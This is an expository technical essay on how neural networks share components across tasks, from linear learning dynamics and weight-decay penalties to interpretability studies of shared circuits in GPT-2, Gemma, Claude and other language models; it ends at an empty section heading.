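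Some conflicts between tasks come from how their inputs enter the shared part of a network. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) studied networks with a shared module and a separate output module for each task, and showed that joint training can hurt performance when the tasks' data are poorly aligned. Aligning the embedding layers raised the average score on five language tasks by 2.35 per cent over BERT-Large, an older Google language model.

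### Shared pathways learn faster

A pathway that serves several tasks receives a training signal from all of them. Suppose that k tasks take the same input, that each has its own output, and that the right answer is always s times the input. In a linear network with one hidden layer, a single neuron could serve all k tasks, or each task could have its own neuron. Let w be the shared neuron's input weight and u the length of the vector formed by its k output weights. During training they change at the rates

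$$\frac{dw}{dt} = u\,(\sqrt{k}\,s - uw), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = w\,(\sqrt{k}\,s - uw)$$

While the weights are small, they grow exponentially at a rate of √k · s. The square root appears because the length of a vector of k equal numbers is √k times the size of each number. A neuron with one task follows the same equations with k = 1, so the shared neuron learns about √k times faster than it does.

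For example, take four tasks with s = 1 and let the product uw start at 0.001. The shared neuron reaches half its final strength after 1.9 units of time. A single-task neuron trained alone would need 3.5, and at 1.9 it would have reached only about 4 per cent of its final strength. If both kinds of neuron are in the same network, they learn from the same remaining error. The shared neuron soon removes most of that error, so the single-task neurons almost stop growing.

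*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes this competition as a race between pathways. The network in the paper had several groups of inputs and outputs. Each example entered through one input group and left through one output group, and gates set by the researchers switched off the other groups. With ten groups on each side, there are 100 routes. Each route counts as a task, although all of them require the same mapping from input to output.

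A middle layer can serve all 100 routes or be divided into separate pathways. According to equations from Saxe and colleagues, full sharing multiplies the learning rate of the input and output layers by 10 and that of the middle layer by 100, compared with one pathway per route. The researchers trained networks on some routes and tested them on the rest. Once training covered about 40 per cent of the routes, the networks reliably developed shared pathways and also succeeded on the untrained routes. With fewer routes, sharing sped up learning less, and the networks failed on untrained ones. The threshold was also about 40 per cent for 1,600 tasks built from small photographs and 10,000 built from handwritten digits.

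The result depended on the size of the starting weights. Networks that started with large weights solved every route they had trained on but failed on the others. Large random weights already supply enough varied features to fit each route with little change, so the network can learn the routes without developing a common representation.

### Which pathways a network chooses for itself

In those experiments, the researchers decided which parts of the network were active for each task. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative, so they switch themselves on and off. Each input named an item and one of three contexts. The network had to list the item's properties, some of which applied in every context and others in only one.

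The ReLU network's error matched that of a gated network with four pathways throughout training. One pathway was active in all three contexts, and each of the others was active in two. No neuron was active in only one context. A gated network with one pathway per context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network's error. Reuse increased with the number of contexts. With five contexts, each context-dependent pathway was active in four.

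This kind of sharing is less tidy than a single circuit that performs a common step, because each pathway that covers two contexts also produces some wrong outputs, which the other pathways cancel. Ablating one of these pathways would harm performance in several contexts at once, just as ablating the single circuit would.

In a simpler classification problem, Jarvis and colleagues found that the network adopted whichever of two solutions was faster to learn. It sometimes learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked. They caution that their method gives little insight when a network has many different patterns of active neurons, as a language model presumably does.

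### Shared weights cost less

Weight decay also favors sharing neurons between tasks, because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. A linear neuron that performs one task of strength s needs an input weight w and an output weight v whose product is s. The penalty w² + v² is smallest when the two weights are equal, which gives 2s. Two tasks with a neuron each therefore have a minimum penalty of 4s. If both tasks need the same input, one neuron can serve them with a single input weight and two output weights. The penalty is then w² + 2v², which is at least 2√2 · s, or about 2.83s. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derive a general penalty that gives both values.

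Most pairs of tasks are neither identical nor unrelated. If each task responds to one direction in the input, and the cosine between the two directions is c, the lowest possible cost in a two-layer linear network is

$$2s\left(\sqrt{1+c} + \sqrt{1-c}\right)$$

When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two square roots also determine how fast the network learns. It learns what the tasks have in common at a rate of s√(1 + c) and what distinguishes them at a rate of s√(1 − c).

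| Cosine between the tasks | Rate for the common part | Rate for the difference | Weight cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00s | 1.00s | 4.00s |
| 0.5 | 1.22s | 0.71s | 3.86s |
| 0.9 | 1.38s | 0.32s | 3.39s |
| 1 | 1.41s | – | 2.83s |

The saving is small unless the tasks are very similar. At a cosine of 0.5 it is about 3 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for identical tasks. Opposite directions (c = −1) save just as much as identical ones, because one neuron can serve both tasks with output weights of opposite sign. Tasks whose gradients conflict early in training may therefore still share a neuron later.

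Sharing can also make a network worse at learning the differences between tasks. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) shows that joint training in linear networks strengthens the signal for what two tasks have in common but brings the signal for their differences closer to the level of the noise in the data. Whether joint training helps or hurts a task depends partly on how much the task relies on those differences.

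The model suggests why addition and multiplication in modular arithmetic would gain little from sharing embeddings. Modulo 97, a wave that is periodic in the numbers (for addition) and one that is periodic in their discrete logarithms (for multiplication) have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.2, so sharing would reduce the cost by about half a per cent. Addition and subtraction can use the same waves, so they could get the full reduction. The model has only two layers, so it leaves out any reduction from sharing the neurons that combine angles.

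A similar argument holds for ReLU neurons. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) considers two neurons that have nearly the same input weights but serve different outputs. Once the input weights are rescaled to length 1, the penalty on a neuron is proportional to the length of its output weights. If those lengths are 3 and 4, the total penalty is 7 units for separate neurons and √(3² + 4²) = 5 for a merged neuron. Shenouda and colleagues prove that merging lowers the total of error and penalty whenever the input weights are close enough, because the penalty then falls by more than any increase in error.

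*The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) studies networks that fit several sets of labels for the same inputs. It finds that joint training can lead to very different solutions from single-task training, even when the tasks are unrelated.

Lippl and Lindsey tested whether sharing features between tasks helps networks on new examples. They generated an auxiliary task with 1,024 examples and a main task with fewer, and controlled which features the two had in common. Joint training generalized better than training on the main task alone when the tasks shared all their features. When the tasks shared only some features, the networks reused those and could still learn new ones.

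### Where transformers depart from these models

The argument from weight size assumes that training finds the solution with the smallest weights. Lippl and Lindsey call this a reasonable heuristic, but it isn't guaranteed. For example, the small ListOps networks often failed to find a solution to sums even though they were large enough to represent one.

The merging proof also requires neurons whose output doubles when their input doubles. ReLU neurons do this, so the proof could apply to a ReLU MLP layer inside a transformer. It doesn't cover attention, where the weights on different positions depend nonlinearly on the input. Many transformers also rescale their internal vectors before each component, so a small vector can still carry a strong signal, and a task's strength is less closely tied to the size of the weights it needs.

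In the toy models, the tasks have separate outputs, whereas most transformers have one output layer and do one task at a time. A shared circuit in such a transformer needs a switch, such as the one that reflects the second number after a minus sign. The switch has its own weights, so sharing is worthwhile only if it saves more weights than the switch adds.

The speed advantage may also be smaller. Researchers usually train transformers with Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a gradient that is consistently √k times larger doesn't produce steps √k times larger. A shared pathway could still develop faster because its gradient is more consistent from one batch to the next, but the equations above don't establish this.

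### What keeps tasks apart

A large network has room for a separate circuit for each task. If weight decay is weak, merging the circuits reduces the weight penalty only slightly, and if the starting weights are large, shared pathways may not learn faster than separate ones. But separate circuits may not form even when the network has room for them. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) examined networks made of partly separate modules and found that the modules took on different functions only when their separation was extreme.

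The form of the penalty also matters. Weight decay is an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute sizes instead, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Suppose two unrelated tasks of strength 1 share a linear network with two hidden neurons. With one neuron per task, the network has four non-zero weights of size 1, and both penalties equal 4. If the network instead spreads both tasks over both neurons, using eight weights of size 0.71, the L2 penalty is still 4 but the L1 penalty rises to 5.66.

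An L1 penalty therefore discourages a network from using the same neurons for unrelated tasks, but not for identical ones. For identical tasks, either penalty is 2.83 with one shared neuron and 4 with two separate neurons.

Separate modules can also develop for other reasons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that brains might dedicate neurons to particular tasks to save energy. Artificial networks have no energy limit, so they are a useful test of whether modules develop without one. The paper cites a study in which simple recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step with the same weights, developed groups of neurons that were active in only one task. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that training recurrent networks on several tasks makes them more modular than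 training them on one. In *Growing Brains*, a brain-inspired training method made neurons with similar functions cluster together and balanced accuracy and sparsity better than an L1 penalty.

### Sparsity and modules in a jointly trained network

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested the L1 penalty most directly in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) for each pair of seven-bit binary numbers, a and b. Each rule had a separate block of outputs.

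The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each rule's output changed. In each layer, they assigned a rule the quarter of the weights that affected it most, leaving out weights with virtually no effect. A weight could belong to several rules. To measure how specialized a weight was, they calculated the share p_r of its total importance that belonged to each rule r, and then

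$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \tfrac{1}{5}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{5}}$$

A weight that matters to only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally to two rules scores 0.375, and one that matters equally to all five scores 0. A layer's modularity, M, is the average of these scores, with more important weights counting more.

Without a penalty, the median M at the end of training was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three layers. The method raises M somewhat because it treats a weight just outside a rule's top quarter as irrelevant to that rule, so these values are the right baseline. With a moderate L1 penalty, M reached 0.88 in the third layer, while the first layer stayed much less specialized. An L2 penalty of the same nominal strength gave lower M in the deeper layers. Sparsity thus separated the rules near the output but left early processing largely shared.

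Shi and colleagues also removed all the weights except those assigned to one rule. The network still did well on that rule but did worse on the others. As in Xu's ablations, the test itself partly produces this selectivity, because it always removes the other rules' output weights. The values of M inside the hidden layers are better evidence of separation.

The researchers then tried reusing the modules as sub-operations. They ran the addition module on a and b, converted its output back to binary, and fed the result and a into the multiplication module to get a(a + b). In a second version, they computed a² and ab separately and added them. With moderate or strong penalties, both versions matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b).

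The researchers made the connections by hand and ran the network's layers twice, whereas the network has to produce all five answers in one pass. Any accurate adder and multiplier could be chained this way, so the result doesn't show that the network itself computes a(a + b) by reusing addition. The network therefore has mostly separate modules for each task near the output, with shared processing before them, and there is no evidence that one rule's module serves as a step in another.

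There is less evidence for transformers. Shi and colleagues found task-selective sets of weights in a small transformer with two layers and 32-dimensional vectors, but they varied the penalty only in the other networks. Whether sparsity causes the separation in transformers is still untested.

They also gave one rule at a time five times the usual weight in the training loss. Emphasizing ab improved average accuracy on all five rules, while emphasizing a² improved that rule but lowered average accuracy on the others. The dot product of two gradients doesn't depend on their order, so a single small step can't explain this asymmetry. Unstable training may account for some of these effects, because the experiment used a learning rate 50 times higher than the researchers' standard setting, and emphasizing a + b made that rule less accurate.

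## Which components pretrained language models reuse across tasks

Researchers chose the tasks for most of the networks discussed so far. A pretrained language model learns from ordinary text, so nobody decides which tasks it trains on or in what proportions. Researchers choose tasks to study after training, write prompts that require them, and look for the circuit that performs each one. They can't retrain a large model on one task alone as a baseline, and they rarely know in advance which algorithm to expect, so their evidence has to come from changing the trained model and observing the effects.

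Several of these studies use path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. The researcher changes one head's output but lets the change reach only one later component, such as another head or the output scores. By working backwards from the answer, the researcher can trace which heads feed into which others.

### Names and colours in GPT-2

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to compare two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at the school, followed by "Robert gave a ring to", and should continue with "Matthew". In the colours task, it reads a solved example, then a list of objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them.

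The model preferred the right name every time, but got only 49.6 per cent of the colours right. It always named one of the three colours in the list, so choosing among them at random would have scored 33 per cent.

The two prompts have little in common as language, but both require the model to pick one item out of several. It does so in three similar steps:

| Step | Names task | Colours task |
|---|---|---|
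| Notice a repetition | Heads detect that "Robert" appears twice | Mostly the same heads detect that the object in the question also appears in the list |
| Use it to guide the choice | Inhibition heads signal which name to ignore | Content-gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score; a negative mover head lowers the score of "Robert" | Mostly the same mover heads attend to the colours and raise the score of the one they attend to most |

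Of the 32 most important heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head mattered only for names, and three content-gatherer heads mattered only for colours. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy on colours fell to 35 per cent, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to three random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

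The 78 per cent overlap between the names and colours tasks is not typical of two arbitrary tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose the colours task because it seemed to need the same strategy as the names task. A task about comparing years shared only three or four of its 18 components with these two tasks. Mover heads are reused more widely. GPT-2 Medium uses seven of them to name a country's capital, and it also uses four of those seven for names and colours, although most of the capitals circuit consists of different components.

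### Making one circuit work like the other

The inhibition heads are also active in the colours task, but they don't help. They spread their attention over all the colours in the list and the answer to the solved example, without attending more to the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the mover heads respond to inhibition in general, not only to inhibited names, then pointing the inhibition heads at the wrong colours should improve the answers. To test this, they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend equally to the two wrong colours.

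| Heads redirected | Accuracy on colours |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

No answer that had been right became wrong. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled on average.

The intervention is stronger evidence of a shared circuit than the count of 25 heads, which doesn't show whether both tasks use a head for the same purpose. Merullo and colleagues had seen inhibition heads steer mover heads in the names task. They used the intervention to test whether the same connection steers the choice between colours, and found that it does. The row for the inhibition heads alone is the most informative, because the negative mover head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to and so would have helped even if the two tasks had no connections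 in common.

The experiment doesn't make GPT-2 Medium better at the task, because the researchers needed the answer to tell which colours were wrong. It also shows that the model didn't reuse a part that was available. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads. The content-gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

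The overlap shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But half of XL's top ten for the names task also acted as mover or negative mover heads on the colours task, though they weren't among the most important heads for that task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can rely on the same kind of step through different heads.

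### Continuing numbers, number words and months

The names and colours tasks share a way of selecting a word. Lan and Barez (2023), in *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model*, asked whether a model also reuses a more abstract relation, "comes next", across different kinds of words. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts in which one person was born in February, the next in March and the next in April, and the model had to supply May. Other prompts replaced the months with numerals (2, 3, 4) or number words (two, three, four).

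To find each circuit, they removed components one at a time and kept those whose removal pushed performance below 80 per cent of the original. Performance here means how strongly the model prefers the next item to a repeat of the last one. They then ran each task using only the circuit found for another. As a control, they used the circuit for the names task:

| Circuit left active | Numerals | Number words | Months |
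|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Names task | −7% | −16% | −9% |

With the names circuit, the model tends to repeat the last item, so not every working circuit can continue a sequence. The sharing is also uneven. The numerals circuit continues months better than the whole model does, presumably because some of the removed components make the right answer less likely, but the months circuit achieves less than half of the whole model's performance on numerals. Number words need the most components, including all but one of the heads in the numerals circuit.

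Three attention heads seem to perform much of the computation the tasks share. Head 4.4 (layer 4, head 4, both counted from zero) detects items that follow one another in a sequence. Head 7.11 passes on information about the most recent of these items. Head 9.1 attends to the last item and makes the model more likely to predict the item that follows it. Removing any one of the three heads lowered performance on every task, by 28 to 73 percentage points.

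Head 9.1's output favoured the next number 87 per cent of the time for numerals up to 100 and 91 per cent of the time for number words. For months, it did not favour the next month but sometimes favoured a rank, such as "third" after "February". The head may therefore place months on the same scale as numbers, with a later component turning the rank back into a month.

That component could be the MLP layer that follows it. In most prompts, the right answer became the model's top prediction only after this layer, and removing the layer reduced performance by more than 90 per cent. But different neurons in the layer could hold separate lists of successors for numerals, number words and months. Lan and Barez did not examine individual neurons, so their evidence for sharing is good for the heads but weaker for the step that produces the answer.

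### Combining circuits for string editing

If a model is built from reusable parts, it should be possible to combine the circuits for two tasks into a circuit for a third. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested this with ten string operations. They trained a 58-million-parameter network on these operations and their combinations instead of using a pretrained language model, so they knew which tasks were in its training data.

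Six of the operations change a single string. Copy turns A B C into A B C, echo into A B C C, repeat into A B C A B C, and reverse into C B A. Swap exchanges the first and last items, and shift moves the first item to the end. To find each circuit, the researchers trained a mask that kept as few activations as possible while preserving the model's output on one operation, and replaced the other activations with their averages. The ten circuits kept between 13 and 39 per cent of the activations.

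Each row below gives the accuracy of a circuit, or of two circuits joined together, when the prompt asks for each of the six operations:

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| Echo | 83% | 93% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
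| Shift | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Repeat and reverse | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Swap and reverse | 57% | 2% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 33% |

The circuits for echo, repeat and swap can all copy, but the copy circuit can do almost nothing else, as one would expect if the other three operations include copying as a step. Any two of the circuits for reverse, swap and shift shared more activations than most pairs did (36 to 42 per cent of those in either circuit), yet these circuits mostly failed at one another's operations. A large overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that one circuit can perform another's operation.

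The most striking result is in the row for repeat and reverse, where neither circuit can echo alone but the two together do so 78 per cent of the time. This may be because the full model can already echo, and joining two circuits activates more of it, perhaps including most of the echo circuit. Mondorf and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which the union moves the model's activations towards an operation it has already learned. A less simple explanation is that the combination writes out the string as repeat does and then adds the last item, which is where reverse begins. Adding the same number of random activations to the repeat circuit would be a useful comparison.

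Joining circuits can also destroy most of an ability. The reverse circuit scores 96 per cent on its own operation but only 10 per cent when joined with the repeat circuit. The circuits interact, so they are not modules that can be freely combined.

### Heads that add a twist to a familiar task

Pretrained models sometimes combine steps without help. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". The pattern is to add the two numbers and then add one, so the answer is 7. Such sums are presumably rare in training text, yet all six models they tested learned the pattern from the examples, and did better with more examples.

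In Google's Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues traced the extra step to three groups of attention heads. They propose that the model first computes the ordinary answer, 2, and then encounters an unexpected 3. The first group registers the difference at the position of the 3. At the last equals sign, the second group retrieves that difference and adds one to the new answer. The third group, in the last two layers, seems to finalize the output.

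The first two groups are connected like the two heads of the induction circuit in the Markov chain networks. Ye and colleagues call the second group function induction heads because they carry over a change instead of copying a token, as an ordinary induction head does.

Six of these heads are enough to produce the difference between the two kinds of addition. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run on ordinary sums, accuracy on the shifted sums fell from 86 per cent to zero, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Replacing the original six removed the extra step without harming addition, so general damage to the model can't explain the result.

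Each head does only part of the work of adding one. For an input x, one head raises the score of x + 1, another lowers the score of x, another lowers the score of x − 1, and another raises the scores of all the digits above x. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones to a run on a plain copying prompt such as "2=2, 3=?", the combined outputs shifted the scores towards the next number. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics for arithmetic, where many partial rules combine to produce the answer, but here the same collection of rules serves several tasks.

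To show this, the researchers applied the same replacement to four other pairs of tasks:

| Task | Ordinary version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, off by two | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 8 |
| Multiple-choice questions | The right letter, such as B | The letter after it, C |
| Caesar cipher | c stays c | c becomes e |
| Addition in base 8 | 25 + 16 = 41 | 25 + 16 = 43 |

In all four tasks, accuracy on the changed version fell substantially and the model went back towards giving the ordinary answers. It still gave some correct answers to the changed versions of the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other components must help there. The heads' outputs also varied with the size of the shift. One head was mainly responsible for shifts of two, and contributed to shifts of one only by lowering the score of the original number.

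The multiple-choice result is the best evidence that the heads are general, because the first step, answering a question about a school or professional subject, has nothing to do with addition. But the second step is a shift along a familiar order in every case, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the same heads would learn other kinds of function.

Base-8 addition shows a cost of reuse. In base 8, the digits run from 0 to 7, so a number written 10 means eight. A model can get the right answer by adding in base 10 and then correcting the result, but the correction depends on the digits:

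| Units digits | Example | Correction to the base-10 answer | How often the model did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up to 7 or less | 60 + 16 | None (76) | 93% |
| Add up to 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | Both digits (48 becomes 50) | 16% |
| Add up to 10 or more | 25 + 16 | Units digit only (41 becomes 43) | 14% |

When the six heads were replaced, the model made no corrections, so whatever it had learned about base 8 depended on them. These heads can add two but seem unable to determine when to do so. A model can therefore use a shared mechanism that doesn't quite fit the task, and be right only when the mismatch doesn't affect the answer.

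Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, though the third group was less clear in Mistral. They also compared the function induction heads with heads that earlier work found to carry the task from the examples to the question in one-step tasks, such as naming a country's capital. In Llama-2 7B, the heads for one-step tasks are all before layer 20 and the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, so the two sets don't overlap even though they do a similar job. This may be because a second step has to happen later in the network than the first.

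### Addition in tables and citations

Researchers designed the tasks above, but a model that has a circuit for addition should also use it when ordinary text requires a sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that traced opposites in three languages, reports examples of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. The second path includes a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues compare this feature to an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums.

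They then searched ordinary text for other places where this feature is active. One was a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, where the model had to predict that an observation that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Another was a table of costs that rose by a nearly constant amount each month. The feature was also active in citations to scientific journals. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a reader who knew when the journal began could work out that year by adding 36 to 1959, though nothing in the citation indicates that addition is needed.

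To test the citation, the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the table entry for the last digit. The circuit for this citation included five features from the simple sums, along with others that represent when the journal began.

This counts against the isolated-skills claim, although the feature itself is close to a stimulus-response pattern, linking a pair of digits to a result. The model uses that pattern across tasks, even when the text contains no plus sign and one of the numbers has to come from memory. How a citation triggers the addition is unknown.

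The same features can also supply an intermediate result. In a line of code that tests the value of (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9. Other features that respond to the form of the expression lead it to multiply the 9 by 3 and output 27.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reuses addition features across tasks, but their examples, which they present as selected cases, don't show how often. Their method replaces the model's MLP layers with an approximation that is easier to interpret, and it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

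Different operations can share number representations too. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles like those in the modular networks. The helix had a strong causal role in addition and subtraction, and some role in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic. According to a published summary of *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, a circuit that adds by rotating circles also appears to be used in tasks outside arithmetic.

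### The same sum in digits and in words

A model with a circuit for sums written in digits could use the same circuit for sums written in words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model gets the answer right when it reuses the circuit this way.

The experiment used 13 models from six families (Qwen-3, Llama 3, Gemma-2, Mistral, OLMo-3 and Phi-4), with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model attempted 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers of two or three digits. Every problem came in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 ="), English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish words and Italian words. Each problem followed one solved example in the same format.

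| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits | Median correlation between use of that circuit and a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% | 0.38 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% | 0.32 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% | 0.29 |

To find the circuits, de Varda and colleagues compared each problem x with a version x′ in which plus and minus had changed places. They recorded the model's answers to both, ŷ and ŷ′, and expressed its preference for the first answer as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, with z standing for any problem the model might be given:

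$$m(z) = \log \frac{P(\hat{y} \mid z)}{P(\hat{y}' \mid z)}, \qquad M(z) = \frac{m(z) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

The second formula rescales the preference so that it is 1 on the original problem and 0 on the changed one. Patching every neuron in turn would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the effect of each patch from a gradient, a method called attribution patching:

$$\text{score}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

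Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and the gradient is measured on x′. If a neuron's activation is 0.5 higher on the original problem, and each unit of activation raises M by 0.1, its score is 0.05.

This method usually uses the correct answer instead of the model's own. In formats where models are mostly wrong, that would pick out neurons that could have produced the correct answer rather than those that produced the model's actual answer.

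The circuit for a format is the 1 per cent of MLP neurons with the highest average scores at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. It excludes attention heads. The circuits for digits and English words share about a quarter of their neurons (14.5 per cent of all neurons in either circuit). For Spanish and Italian, the figure is about one in seven or eight, compared with about one in a hundred for two random sets of that size.

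Models whose circuits overlapped more also tended to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result could be due to chance with so few models. These correlations are hard to interpret because a generally better model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy for unrelated reasons.

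For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the neurons in the model's digit circuit. Within a single model, answers were more likely to be right when this total was higher. This correlation was statistically significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. A correlation of 0.38 explains only about 14 per cent of the variation in correctness.

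Models almost always answered incorrectly when they made little use of the digit circuit. They were more likely to be right when they used it heavily, but they still made mistakes. The circuit therefore seems nearly necessary, but not sufficient, for solving these problems in words.

### How far the prediction depends on the circuit

Because attribution patching is an approximation, the researchers also ran the actual patches in all 13 models. While a model processed the changed problem, they set the neurons in the digit circuit to their activations from the original problem and measured how much of the original preference returned. More of it returned on problems the model had solved. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and significant in 32. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer gave much weaker correlations.

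De Varda and colleagues describe this as a causal dependency. The patches show that the neurons influence which answer the model prefers, but the link between that influence and correctness is still a correlation across problems, and something else could affect both. For example, problems with three numbers are probably harder than those with two and might also engage the circuit less.

A comparison with four other predictors in Llama-3.1 8B addresses part of this concern. Two were classifiers, trained on 2,000 problems written in digits, that used the model's internal activations to predict whether it would answer correctly. These classifiers could have picked up signs of difficulty. The other two predictors measured the model's confidence. Use of the digit circuit still improved the prediction in all three languages, and it predicted correctness as well as or better than both classifiers.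 The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness about as well as the circuit in English and better in Spanish and Italian, where it accounted for 20.4 and 11.1 per cent of the variation, compared with 5.3 and 6.0 per cent for the circuit.

The researchers ran two further experiments in the same model to find out what is special about the digit circuit. When they located it using only problems that the model had got wrong, it no longer predicted success on problems written in words. They used 400 problems instead of 1,600, so this circuit may also be less accurate. When they matched the share of correct answers across formats, the circuit for each format predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. Even the circuit for Italian words predicted success in digits. These results are consistent with a common arithmetic circuit that each format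 engages to a different degree. Digits would then be a useful starting point mainly because models are good at them.

The study identifies neurons but not the steps they carry out, as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct test, similar to the one Merullo and colleagues ran on colours, would be to take a problem that a model solves in digits but not in words, copy the digit circuit's activations into the run on words, and see whether the answer becomes correct. De Varda and colleagues patched activations only between a problem and the same problem with plus and minus swapped.

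## Where overlap misleads, and the evidence for separate heuristics

Chance explains very little of the overlap that de Varda and colleagues found, because their circuits were small, but it explains more of the overlap between larger circuits.

### Overlap by chance

Suppose each of two circuits contains a fraction q of a model's N components, and that the choices have nothing to do with each other. On average they have q²N components in common and cover 2qN − q²N between them. Circuit overlap, as a share of everything in either circuit, is then about

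$$J = \frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

Two random circuits that each contain 10 per cent of the components overlap by 1/19, or about 5 per cent, and two that each contain 30 per cent overlap by nearly 18 per cent. The circuits for the names and colours tasks in GPT-2 Medium overlap by 78 per cent, far more than the 4 per cent or so expected of random circuits of the same size.

Overlap rises quickly if every task needs some of the same components, such as the heads that carry words to the end of the prompt. Suppose each circuit again holds 10 per cent of the components, half of them needed by every task and half chosen at random. The expected overlap is then about 36 per cent, although the tasks have nothing specific in common.

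### What a sound test adds

Comparing a circuit with random sets of components accounts for chance overlap if the sets match the circuit in size and type. For example, random attention heads are a poor control for a circuit made mostly of MLP layers.

Researchers can detect general-purpose parts by ablating the components that two tasks share and measuring the damage to both tasks and to an unrelated one. The correlations between head ablations and length transfer in the addition networks are hard to interpret, partly because heads that only pass digits along would matter to both tasks.

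Patching between the two tasks then shows whether they use the components for the same purpose.

| Tasks harmed by ablating the common components | Patching from one task into the other | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, beyond the harm from a random set | – | Chance overlap, or backup components |
| Both, and the unrelated task | – | General-purpose parts |
| Only the two related tasks | Has no useful effect | The same components hold separate information for each task |
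| Only the two related tasks | Changes the answer as predicted | A shared step |

### Components that every task seems to need

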